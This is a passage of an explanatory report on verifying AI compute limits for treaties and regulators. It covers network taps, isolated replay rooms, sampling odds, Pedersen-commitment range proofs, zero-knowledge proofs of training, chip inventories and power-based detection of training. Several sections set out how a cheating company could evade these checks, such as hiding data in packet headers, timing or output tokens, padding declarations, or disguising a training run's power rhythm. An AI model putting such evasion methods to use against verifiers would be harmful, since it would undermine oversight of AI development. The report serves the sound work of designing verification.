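Cankaya's experiments cover inference, but most compute thresholds concern training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a system that uses an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications an Nvidia chip did in training or inference. Training on thousands of chips also involves adding up results across the network, and an auditor would need to reproduce the order of those additions.

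### Network taps and the isolated room

Re-execution starts from the company's own account of what went into a computation, whereas a tap gives the verifier a record that the company can't rewrite. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states could use a tap without seeing each other's secrets. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its errors.

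Guards and sensors first ensure that a group of AI chips can communicate with the outside only through tapped links. The tap then hashes each customer's question and the answer in small groups of packets, without detecting file boundaries, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

The company needs to know that the tap isn't sending out its secrets along with the hashes. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything that leaves the tap. The company recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match the tap's output. It keeps the traffic, or enough information to regenerate it, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

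Weeks later the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link into an isolated room inside the company's data center. The company supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries, and the batch sizes and software versions needed for the replay. The room contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and tests whether the work was allowed, for example whether it was inference on an approved model. The clusters compare their results, and the outcome leaves the room only if they agree. If everything is in order, the room can release just the hashes that the verifier challenged.

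Computationally heavy replays need fast chips that perhaps neither side fully trusts. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip only the inputs and having a simple, trusted computer compare the chip's output with the company's claim. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

A check can also end early. If the company can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different output, the company may have lied, or it may have logged the wrong software version. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. The draft does not settle how to investigate, which is partly a political question.

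Training is harder to tap than inference. For inference, the monitored group can be a few hundred chips, because little besides questions and answers needs to cross its boundary. A training run constantly exchanges data among all its chips, so the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise the verifier must tap the much faster links inside the cluster. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, and taps on internal links 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data center, the outside taps would cost under $1 million and the internal taps $20 million to $150 million. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Internal taps alone could exceed the 1 percent target.

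A company could still smuggle out the results of secret work in traffic that looks normal, for example by hiding a message in unused parts of a packet's header or in the timing between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that overwrites those header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to be unpredictable, so each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

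The model's answers are the largest remaining channel. If the auditor tolerates small rounding differences, a cheat can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, a company could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about a thousand bits a day. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, measures this leftover capacity. The better a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less hidden information the output can carry.

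### How many samples to check

Neither re-execution nor the isolated room can cover every job, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share f of the workloads is false. One random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1 percent and k = 500, the checks succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. With f = 0.01 percent and the same k, the probability is about 5 percent.

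| Checks | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

For a 95 percent chance of detection, the verifier needs about 3 / f checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of workloads, so a data center ten times larger needs no more checks to detect the same share f.

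The share of chips that matters depends on the rule. At full speed, 1 percent of 200,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which would seriously violate any limit near 10^25. A share of 0.01 percent is 20 chips, which could do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That hardly matters under a threshold of 10^26, but it is far above 10^22, where monitoring would begin under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

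The chance of catching a cheat also grows the longer the cheating continues. If 0.01 percent of the work is false every day and the verifier makes 500 checks a day, the chance of detection reaches 95 percent after 60 days. Cankaya, like Shavit, assumes that such odds would deter a cheat, but they would not deter a state that no longer cares about being caught.

The formula assumes that the verifier picks samples only after the company has committed to its records. Otherwise the company could prepare honest records for only the sampled jobs. It also assumes that every check on a false workload exposes it. If a check exposes a false workload only half the time, f is in effect halved, and 500 checks at a 1 percent false share have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one false workload.

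The chance of catching a false declaration also depends on whether the verifier samples jobs or GPU-hours. Suppose Company A declares 10,000 jobs, and one of them is a false training run that took 5 percent of its GPU-hours. If the verifier picks jobs at random, f is 0.01 percent and 500 checks will probably miss the run. Picking GPU-hours at random raises f to 5 percent, and 60 checks then have a 95 percent chance of finding it. No sample can include a job on chips outside the monitored site.

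### Whose chips to trust

Cankaya and supporters of flexHEG disagree about whether two rivals could ever trust the same chip. Supporters argue that a rule built into hardware can stop a violation, while a replay finds it weeks later. The guarantee processor stays with the chip wherever the owner takes it, and it can check private data without showing it to anyone. Baker and colleagues think features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer, but they also point to unsolved technical problems and to suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

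Cankaya thinks that states such as the US and China cannot rely on shared chips because they don't trust the suppliers. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing the trace impurities in the silicon, without adding any parts, and that this change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would therefore let each side use its own processors and compare the results. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

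The guarantee processor in flexHEG could be much simpler than an AI chip and have a published design that both sides inspect. But inspectors would still have to confirm that the finished processor matches the design, and the history of arms control suggests that this is very difficult.

Cankaya's system has its own demands:

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
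| Attestation | The chip maker, its suppliers and the secrecy of its keys | The same chip maker |
| flexHEG | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its makers | That the processor doesn't leak data or halt permitted work |
| Taps and isolated room | Its own computers, the optical parts and the guards around the chips | Its own computers, the optical parts and the seal on the room |

The company would be letting a rival's programmable computers handle its model weights and customers' data inside its own building. Cankaya admits that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter, so the room needs stricter isolation than the rest of the data center. Each monitored site may need such a room.

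Cankaya has the stronger argument for rival states, since nobody has shown how to prove that a complex chip has no backdoor. The argument is weaker for a regulator and a company in the same country. If both already rely on Nvidia's chips, attestation gives the regulator useful evidence now, and flexHEG could add enforcement later. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools that also enforce rules can be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

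### What people have built

Attestation is the furthest along of the three methods because chips with the necessary features are on the market. Exact replay works in software for small tests. Taps are established products in other industries. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, but a rival state would not trust the equipment as the company does.

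The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues exists only as a simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. Others have built equipment that cleans packet labels at full speed, but always for an owner who trusted the equipment. The isolated room, with its three clusters that check one another, is still a proposal.

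Chips could keep the results of secret work in memory between declared jobs, so a verifier may want proof that the company has erased them. Engineers have tested a technique for this, in which the verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for random pieces of it back. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this takes about 24 hours for Nvidia's GB200, mainly because disks are slow to write, and about 43 minutes for one of its compute trays, not counting the disks.

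Two pilots are combining these parts. Amodo Design, a British engineering firm, was building a system with network taps and re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200s in July 2026, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's testbed runs inside a government-funded research institute, whose own red team, a group hired to break the system, decides what to attack. The institute will publish the results over an 18-month project even if the system fails. Lucid concedes that its sixteen-chip testbed is far smaller than a frontier cluster and that nobody knows how to scale the design to 100,000 chips.

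Amodo's review of the field, as Lucid summarizes it, rates several parts "not on track", including the security of the replay servers and ways to confirm that taps are properly installed. Independent testers had not started attacking re-execution systems.

A regulator can prepare for these methods before they are ready. It could require Company A to commit to its checkpoints as it trains and to log its software versions, chip models, batch sizes and the order of its training data. If the company doesn't record these during the run, a future auditor with better tools may be unable to replay it.

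## Proving that a total stays under a limit without revealing it

When a verifier re-executes part of a run, somebody's computers have to handle the company's weights and data again. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, could avoid this. A company might use one to show that its runs total less than 10^26 FLOP while keeping each run's figure secret.

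The claim that a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP could mean that the figures in the company's log add up to less than 10^26. Companies can prove this today with very little computation. The claim could also mean that the chips actually performed less than 10^26 FLOP, which nobody can yet prove for a large training run.

### Adding up hidden entries

Auditors can't add up ordinary hash commitments, because the hashes of 3 and 4 have no useful relation to the hash of 7. Pedersen commitments, a scheme from 1991, do allow addition. Everyone agrees on a large prime number and two public bases, g and h. To commit to a figure v, the company picks a secret random number r and calculates

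C = g^v × h^r

It divides the result by the prime and publishes the remainder. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two figures.

This toy version uses the prime 107 and the bases 4 and 9. Company E has three runs and must keep their total below 10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Hidden figure (10^25 FLOP) | Random number | Calculation | Published commitment |
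|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4^4 × 9^5 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4^2 × 9^6 | 87 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4^1 × 9^4 | 29 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 4^7 × 9^15 | 102 |

The auditor sees only 12, 87 and 29. Their product is 30,276, which leaves a remainder of 102 when divided by 107, as 4^7 × 9^15 does. The auditor now has a commitment to the total without knowing what it is. Company E could open the commitment by revealing 7 and 15 while keeping the individual runs secret.

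To hide the total as well, Company E needs a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two bounds. In whole units, a total below 10 is at most 9, so the company has to show that 9 minus the total isn't negative. The auditor can work out the commitment to this difference alone. 4^9 leaves 101, and 44 is the number that leaves 101 when multiplied by 102. So 44 is a commitment to 9 − 7 = 2, though the auditor doesn't know that the difference is 2. Company E then does the following:

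1. It writes 2 in binary as 0010, meaning no eights, no fours, one two and no ones.
2. It publishes a commitment to each digit: 81, 9, 47 and 86.
3. It proves that each of these commitments hides either 0 or 1.

The auditor calculates 81^8 × 9^4 × 47^2 × 86 and gets the remainder 44, so the digits make up the hidden difference. Four binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 15, so the difference isn't negative.

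The proof in step 3 works because a commitment to 0 is a power of 9, and a commitment to 1 becomes a power of 9 when divided by 4. The company answers a random challenge to show that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases, without revealing which. If it knew the exponent in neither case, it could answer correctly only by luck.

Company E also needs a range proof for each run. Exponents in this toy system wrap around at 53, so a figure of 47 acts like −6. Without range proofs, the company could commit to 12, 3 and 47, and the total would count as 9 even though the first run alone broke the limit. If the company proves that every figure is between 0 and 15, the total is at most 45, which is too small to wrap around.

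In the toy version, Company E could also claim later that its first run took 2 units instead of 4, because 4^2 × 9^2 leaves 12 too. Real systems use numbers of more than 70 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second answer like this without knowing which power of g equals h. The regulator should therefore derive h from a published phrase by a public formula, so that nobody can choose an h for which they know that power.

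The cryptocurrency Monero has hidden payment amounts this way since 2017. A company could record its compute in units of 10^20 FLOP, so that 10^26 FLOP is a million units and each figure needs about 20 binary digits. The range proofs for Company E's three runs and its total would together take up about a kilobyte. In the log, a Pedersen commitment would replace the hash of the FLOP figure. The auditor would multiply all the commitments the company logged for the period, so the company couldn't leave one out of the total.

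Like the log's other proofs, this one is only as true as the entries, so the understated Run 17 would pass.

### Proofs of the computation itself

A company has to turn the computation into equations to prove what the chips did. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover commits to the computation's intermediate values and proves that they satisfy every equation. Checking the proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow. AI chips are built for rough 16-bit arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers up to about 256 bits long. The intermediate values also take up far more memory than the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

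Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs of training steps for small networks. In *zkDL*, Sun and Zhang (2023) presented what they call the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to Balan and colleagues, it takes under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) aimed for a proof that stays short and quick to check. Theirs takes about 15 minutes per update on an older image-recognition network.

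For larger models, existing systems can prove only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. VeriLoRA, one of these systems, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 200 seconds per step, one chip could prove 10,000 steps in about 23 days, which a company might accept for a small job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar proof that ties the finished model to a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. Neither approach works at anything near the scale of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

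### The June 2026 design

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the company lock in its records during training and then prove only random samples of them. The design covers pre-training (the main training run) for dense models.

Suppose Company A declares a maximum of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its run of 100,000 steps. The audit would go like this:

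1. Company A publishes one hash that fixes its dataset, its starting weights, its declared limits and a machine-readable description of one training step. The limits are public and the description stays private. The auditor commits to a secret random number, the seed.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. Company A runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the description. It can't prepare a fake step in advance because it doesn't know which items the auditor will pick.
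3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Network taps, or network cards that sign their own records, separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last value and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
5. For each chosen step, Company A reloads the saved weights, repeats the step and gives the results to a public checking program. This program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs.

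The checking program confirms that the results match the hashes from training, then recalculates a sample of them with the same rounding that the chips used. Earlier systems converted the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one on the chips. Baker and colleagues had also objected that earlier proofs exposed the model's design. With this method, the auditor would learn only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the combined proof would be about 200 kilobytes and that an auditor could check it on a laptop in milliseconds.

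Each step proof also carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f, where F(t) must not exceed the declared maximum

Here f is the FLOP in one step, which is 2.6 × 10^21 for Company A. If the company kept training past its planned 100,000 steps, step 115,385 would take the counter past 3 × 10^26, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for that step.

The program calculates f from the private description and doesn't measure it on the chips. A company could therefore try to do more work than it described, but the design has a check for each way of doing this:

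- **A wider model.** Its weight tables have a different shape, so their hashes don't fit the declared positions.
- **More layers.** The extra layers change the values that the last declared layer receives in the backward calculation, and they add network traffic.
- **More data.** If the company trains on twice the committed data, half the steps use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding one. For 10 percent more data, the auditor needs 49 checks.
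- **More steps.** The taps record more exchanges between servers than the chain has entries for.

An auditor who cares only about the compute limit could run these checks for an estimated $15,000 to $25,000. But the design depends on the taps, because without them a company could invent consistent records for a run that never happened while its chips did something else. The auditor needs trusted hardware in the data center but doesn't need to see the weights. The counter also covers only one run, so a company could split its work into several runs that each stay under the limit.

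### How much the samples catch

For each table of results that the auditor checks, the program recalculates 4,605 random entries. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^-20. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, the program must recalculate 46,052 entries to make that chance equally small.

This near certainty applies only to the tables the auditor opens, and most steps go unchecked. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps and 1 percent of all the steps are false, the chance of missing every false one is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step is false, the same audit has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call the design "detection-grade". One false step hardly matters for a FLOP limit, but it could matter for a ban on certain training data.

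### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculated the cost for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Item | Estimate | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing identical results | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% | Projected from a less efficient test version |
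| Proofs of sampled steps | $326,000 | 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing weights | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% | Calculated for the latest 100 steps |
| Total | $2–10 million | About 2–10% | |

Most of the overhead comes from making the chips give the same result each time, which slowed training by 1.6 percent on texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent on texts of 8,192. These figures cover only one way of dividing the work among chips. When the chips inside a server split each layer, the existing methods of adding results in a fixed order lose at least 64 percent of the bandwidth. The three researchers think a custom routine could avoid most of that loss.

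The storage estimate is too low if the auditor picks steps after training ends, because the weights from any step might then be needed. Keeping the weights from 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, so keeping them from all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to save occasional checkpoints and recreate any step exactly from them.

The cost of the proofs is the least certain figure because nobody has measured the proving speed. Even at ten times the estimated cost, the proofs would take only about 3 percent of the training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. They estimate custom verification chips would take six to ten years.

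### Why an earlier estimate was 500,000 times

Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a computation in zero knowledge takes about 500,000 times as much compute as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this as an estimate for training, but it is a rough calculation for inference. In a 2024 test, one A100 took 803 seconds to prove an inference pass by a model with 13 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues assumed that the pass covered one token. The same chip normally handles 668 tokens per second, so it could process about 536,000 tokens in the time the proof took.

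Xia and colleagues list the same 803 seconds as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens, which cuts the ratio to about 260. That is probably too low, because chips read text faster than they write it. The pass takes about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, which an A100 could do in 0.17 seconds at peak speed, so the ratio is at most about 4,700.

Sampling accounts for the rest of the gap. Based on the June design's figures, checking every multiplication in one step would cost about $3 billion, while running the step costs about $1,000. Checking only sampled entries cuts the $3 billion to $14,000. Doing that for all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The proposed audit costs $326,000 because it checks only ten steps in full and about 10,600 smaller pieces of other steps.

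### Gaps in the design and results since June

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers. For a mixture-of-experts model, the company would also have to commit to which parameters were active for each token, because these are selected as the model runs. For reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover how the model generated its attempts. With several data centers, different parties may control the links that the auditor wants to tap. The taps also can't capture traffic between chips inside one server.

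These gaps are large. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and reinforcement learning accounted for about 44 percent of the compute that Thomson Reuters reported for its model.

Hardware faults can also make an honest company fail a check. Chips silently produce a wrong result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. A company that cheated could blame its failed check on such a fault, and nobody has a reliable test to tell faults from cheating.

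The riskiest open problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust the parameters. As of June, nobody had demonstrated such a proof in the chips' own number format for a complete language model with even a million parameters. The zkDL network was larger, but it was not a language model, and its proof used numbers converted to another format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation would force them to redesign the protocol.

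Published work since June has not solved this problem. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving backpropagation. The company commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves how well the model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. A regulator that uses compute as a first filter could use such proofs for the capability tests that follow, but they give no information about training compute. Liang and colleagues call proving every backward pass at this scale impractical with current techniques. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues compared in November proves a full pre-training run.

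Proofs of inference are improving faster. Xia and colleagues cite the vendor Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the 2024 test, on a model more than twice the size, though the chips and settings differ.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", to adopt if they mature into a better choice than the isolated room. Both approaches need network taps and benefit from exactly repeatable computation, so a data center that prepares for the isolated room could switch to proofs later.

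## Finding compute that nobody declared

Isolated rooms and zero-knowledge proofs test only the work that a company declares, in data centers where it has let the verifier in. Company A could pass every such test and still train a prohibited model on chips that never appear in its log. The network gateway by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared chips.

Undeclared work can run on chips the verifier knows about, during hours missing from the log, or on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat detecting each as a separate task and point out that a rational cheat will choose whichever method is less likely to expose it. If a regulator would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, its chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30 percent.

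### Counting the chips

A chip inventory lists every AI chip with its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that inspectors could start now by visiting each declared data center, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are. Servers around the world would each send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 km from the server. But a stolen key would defeat this check, as it would attestation, and most chips already in use lack the security features the method needs.

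Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites and few companies make the chips' parts. For example, only three firms produce the fast memory that advanced AI chips need.

Chips already sold are harder to track. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

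*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If they are as fast as H100s, 1 percent of them could do 10^25 FLOP in a month at 40 percent utilization.

### Accounting for every hour

Once the verifier knows how many chips a company has, it can compare their total capacity with the declared work. This comparison is called compute accounting. Suppose Company A has 100,000 H100-class chips. In a 30-day month they provide 100,000 × 720 = 72 million GPU-hours. The company's log accounts for 68 million, so 4 million are missing. At 40 percent utilization, those hours could supply

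4,000,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the EU's 10^25 threshold but about six times the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Two such months would exceed the EU threshold.

Company A may have an innocent explanation. If its chips stood idle between jobs for 5 percent of the month, that would account for 3.6 million GPU-hours. Hardware failures also take up time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a Meta training run with one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a rate that would give Company A 1,440 failures a month. If each failure took one chip out of service for a day, the company would lose only about 35,000 GPU-hours. But a single failed chip can stop a whole training run. If each failure stopped a job on 16,384 chips for ten minutes, the loss would be 3.9 million GPU-hours,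 nearly the whole gap. The auditor therefore needs to know when jobs stopped and restarted.

The declared hours are uncertain too, because Company A may have declared more hours than its work needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check:

| Method | Total compute | Share that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours in which the chips were active | Declared FLOP divided by the chips' peak speed times the highest plausible utilization |
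| Energy | FLOP estimated from power readings | Declared FLOP, with an allowance for operations that the chips repeat |
| Physical pattern | Hours in which the chips were active | Hours whose power or network pattern matches a job the verifier has checked |

The chip-hours method depends heavily on the utilization the auditor considers plausible. At 40 percent, Company A's 68 million declared hours amount to 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor thinks the same work could have run at 50 percent, it would have needed only 54.4 million hours. The gap then grows from 4 million to 17.6 million hours, enough for 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware.

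A company could also pad its declarations to account for the missing hours. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and useless operations, and they expect the useless operations to be harder to find. Re-running samples of the declared jobs helps, but it shows how much work a job needed only if the auditor can rule out padding.

### Limiting the links between chips

A regulator can also make it hard to train models on chips that are only needed for inference. Training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth to the outside for text.

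Suppose each chip in such a group generates 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes three bytes, so the group needs to send out 768 kilobytes a second. Over a connection limited to that rate, sending one full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, would take 12 days. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, and a run has many thousands of steps.

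Newer training methods weaken this limit because they exchange updates less often and compress them more than a hundredfold. Each exchange would then take a couple of hours. The regulator should therefore leave little spare bandwidth, which is easier for a text service than for one that generates video.

A group can also train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s could do 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is more than the draft treaty allows but well below the EU and Californian thresholds.

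Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build these limits with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the site but wouldn't have to see any code.

### How much work a power reading allows

A meter on the supply cable doesn't rely on any chip or software that the company controls. It can test Company A's claim that its chips were idle, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. It is less useful for working out how much computation the busy chips did.

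In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 uses per operation. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the most energy-intensive values they tried. A verifier who has only power readings therefore can't tell many low-energy operations from a few high-energy ones.

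They then calculated how much hidden work a power reading could miss, even if the verifier knows that the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

- **Energy:** A 16-bit operation can cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so each declared operation could cover for up to 1.09 picojoules of other work. A hidden 8-bit operation costs as little as 0.51, so there could be 2.1 hidden operations for each declared one. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 26 percent of capacity. The total is 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.
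- **Time:** The chip has 58 percent of its time left, and 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, which also gives 1.16.

This is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the verifier can impose every extra check they considered, such as rerunning the declared work under known operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059.

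Even that bound is too loose to resolve the question of Company A's missing hours. At peak speed, its chips could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the month, and 5.9 percent of that is 1.5 × 10^25, more than twice what the missing 4 million hours could have supplied. The calculation also assumes that the A100 figures hold for H100s, which nobody has shown. Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s with the chip's own energy counter and couldn't hold the clock speed constant.

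### Recognizing training by its rhythm

A power meter that takes several readings a second gives more information than a monthly energy total. In a large training run, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In October, the same three researchers tested whether a verifier could use this difference (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). They simulated the power use of a data center that spends 90 percent of its AI power on one large job, either training or inference, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs run in the background. They also simulated the outside meter, including its noise.

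The detector splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slowly. Astronomers use a similar method to search for faint gravitational waves. The detector has to track these changes because a training run speeds up and slows down, for example when chips overheat. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of those whose frequency drifted moderately.

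The detector found at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, when the meter took at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it found 33 percent. Each reading must also cover no more than half a second, so a billing meter that records usage every fifteen minutes would not work.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, an extreme variation in the amount of work per training step, hid a large share of runs. They tested two versions of it:

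| | Version that hid best | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings that escaped detection | 73% | 55% |
| Runs that the detector caught | 87% within a day | All within six hours |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

The figures for whole runs use a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. At 1 percent per recording, an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. The detector therefore combines evidence from many recordings before raising an alarm. Watching for longer wouldn't catch every run, because 25 of the 200 runs that used the best version gave a signal too weak to build up over time.

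The extra compute is a real deterrent if it also applies to large models. At 93 percent, Company A's missing hours would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally on 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the researchers measured the extra compute on a model with 30 million parameters, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Better training settings have already reduced the 93 percent to 81 percent.

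Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real multi-chip data center. They based the training signal on published measurements, but designed the inference signal themselves and didn't check it against real traces. Real inference may be more regular than theirs, especially when servers process large batches of requests offline. Some scientific programs and the A100's power-control system also produce regular power cycles. An honest site might therefore trigger more alarms than the simulation predicts.

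The simulation also leaves out batteries large enough to flatten a data center's power use, which an operator might install simply to protect the grid. The verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips. The detector also doesn't cover training in which the chips don't work in step. Some sites may have permission to train small models, and the detector can't measure a run's size from its rhythm.

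Other researchers have measured real hardware, but only one chip at a time. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Four ways of disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings from an Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses H200 recordings in which training is hidden inside declared inference. A whole-site meter would pick up a much weaker and slower version of these signals.

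### Signs from outside

A verifier can only install meters at sites it knows about. To find the others, it has to use satellite images, heat and demand on the electricity grid. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how these signs weaken as sites get smaller. The last column below shows how much computation each site could do in a year at 40 percent utilization.

| H100-class chips | Power | Visible signs | FLOP in a year |
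|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | 1.2 × 10^26 |
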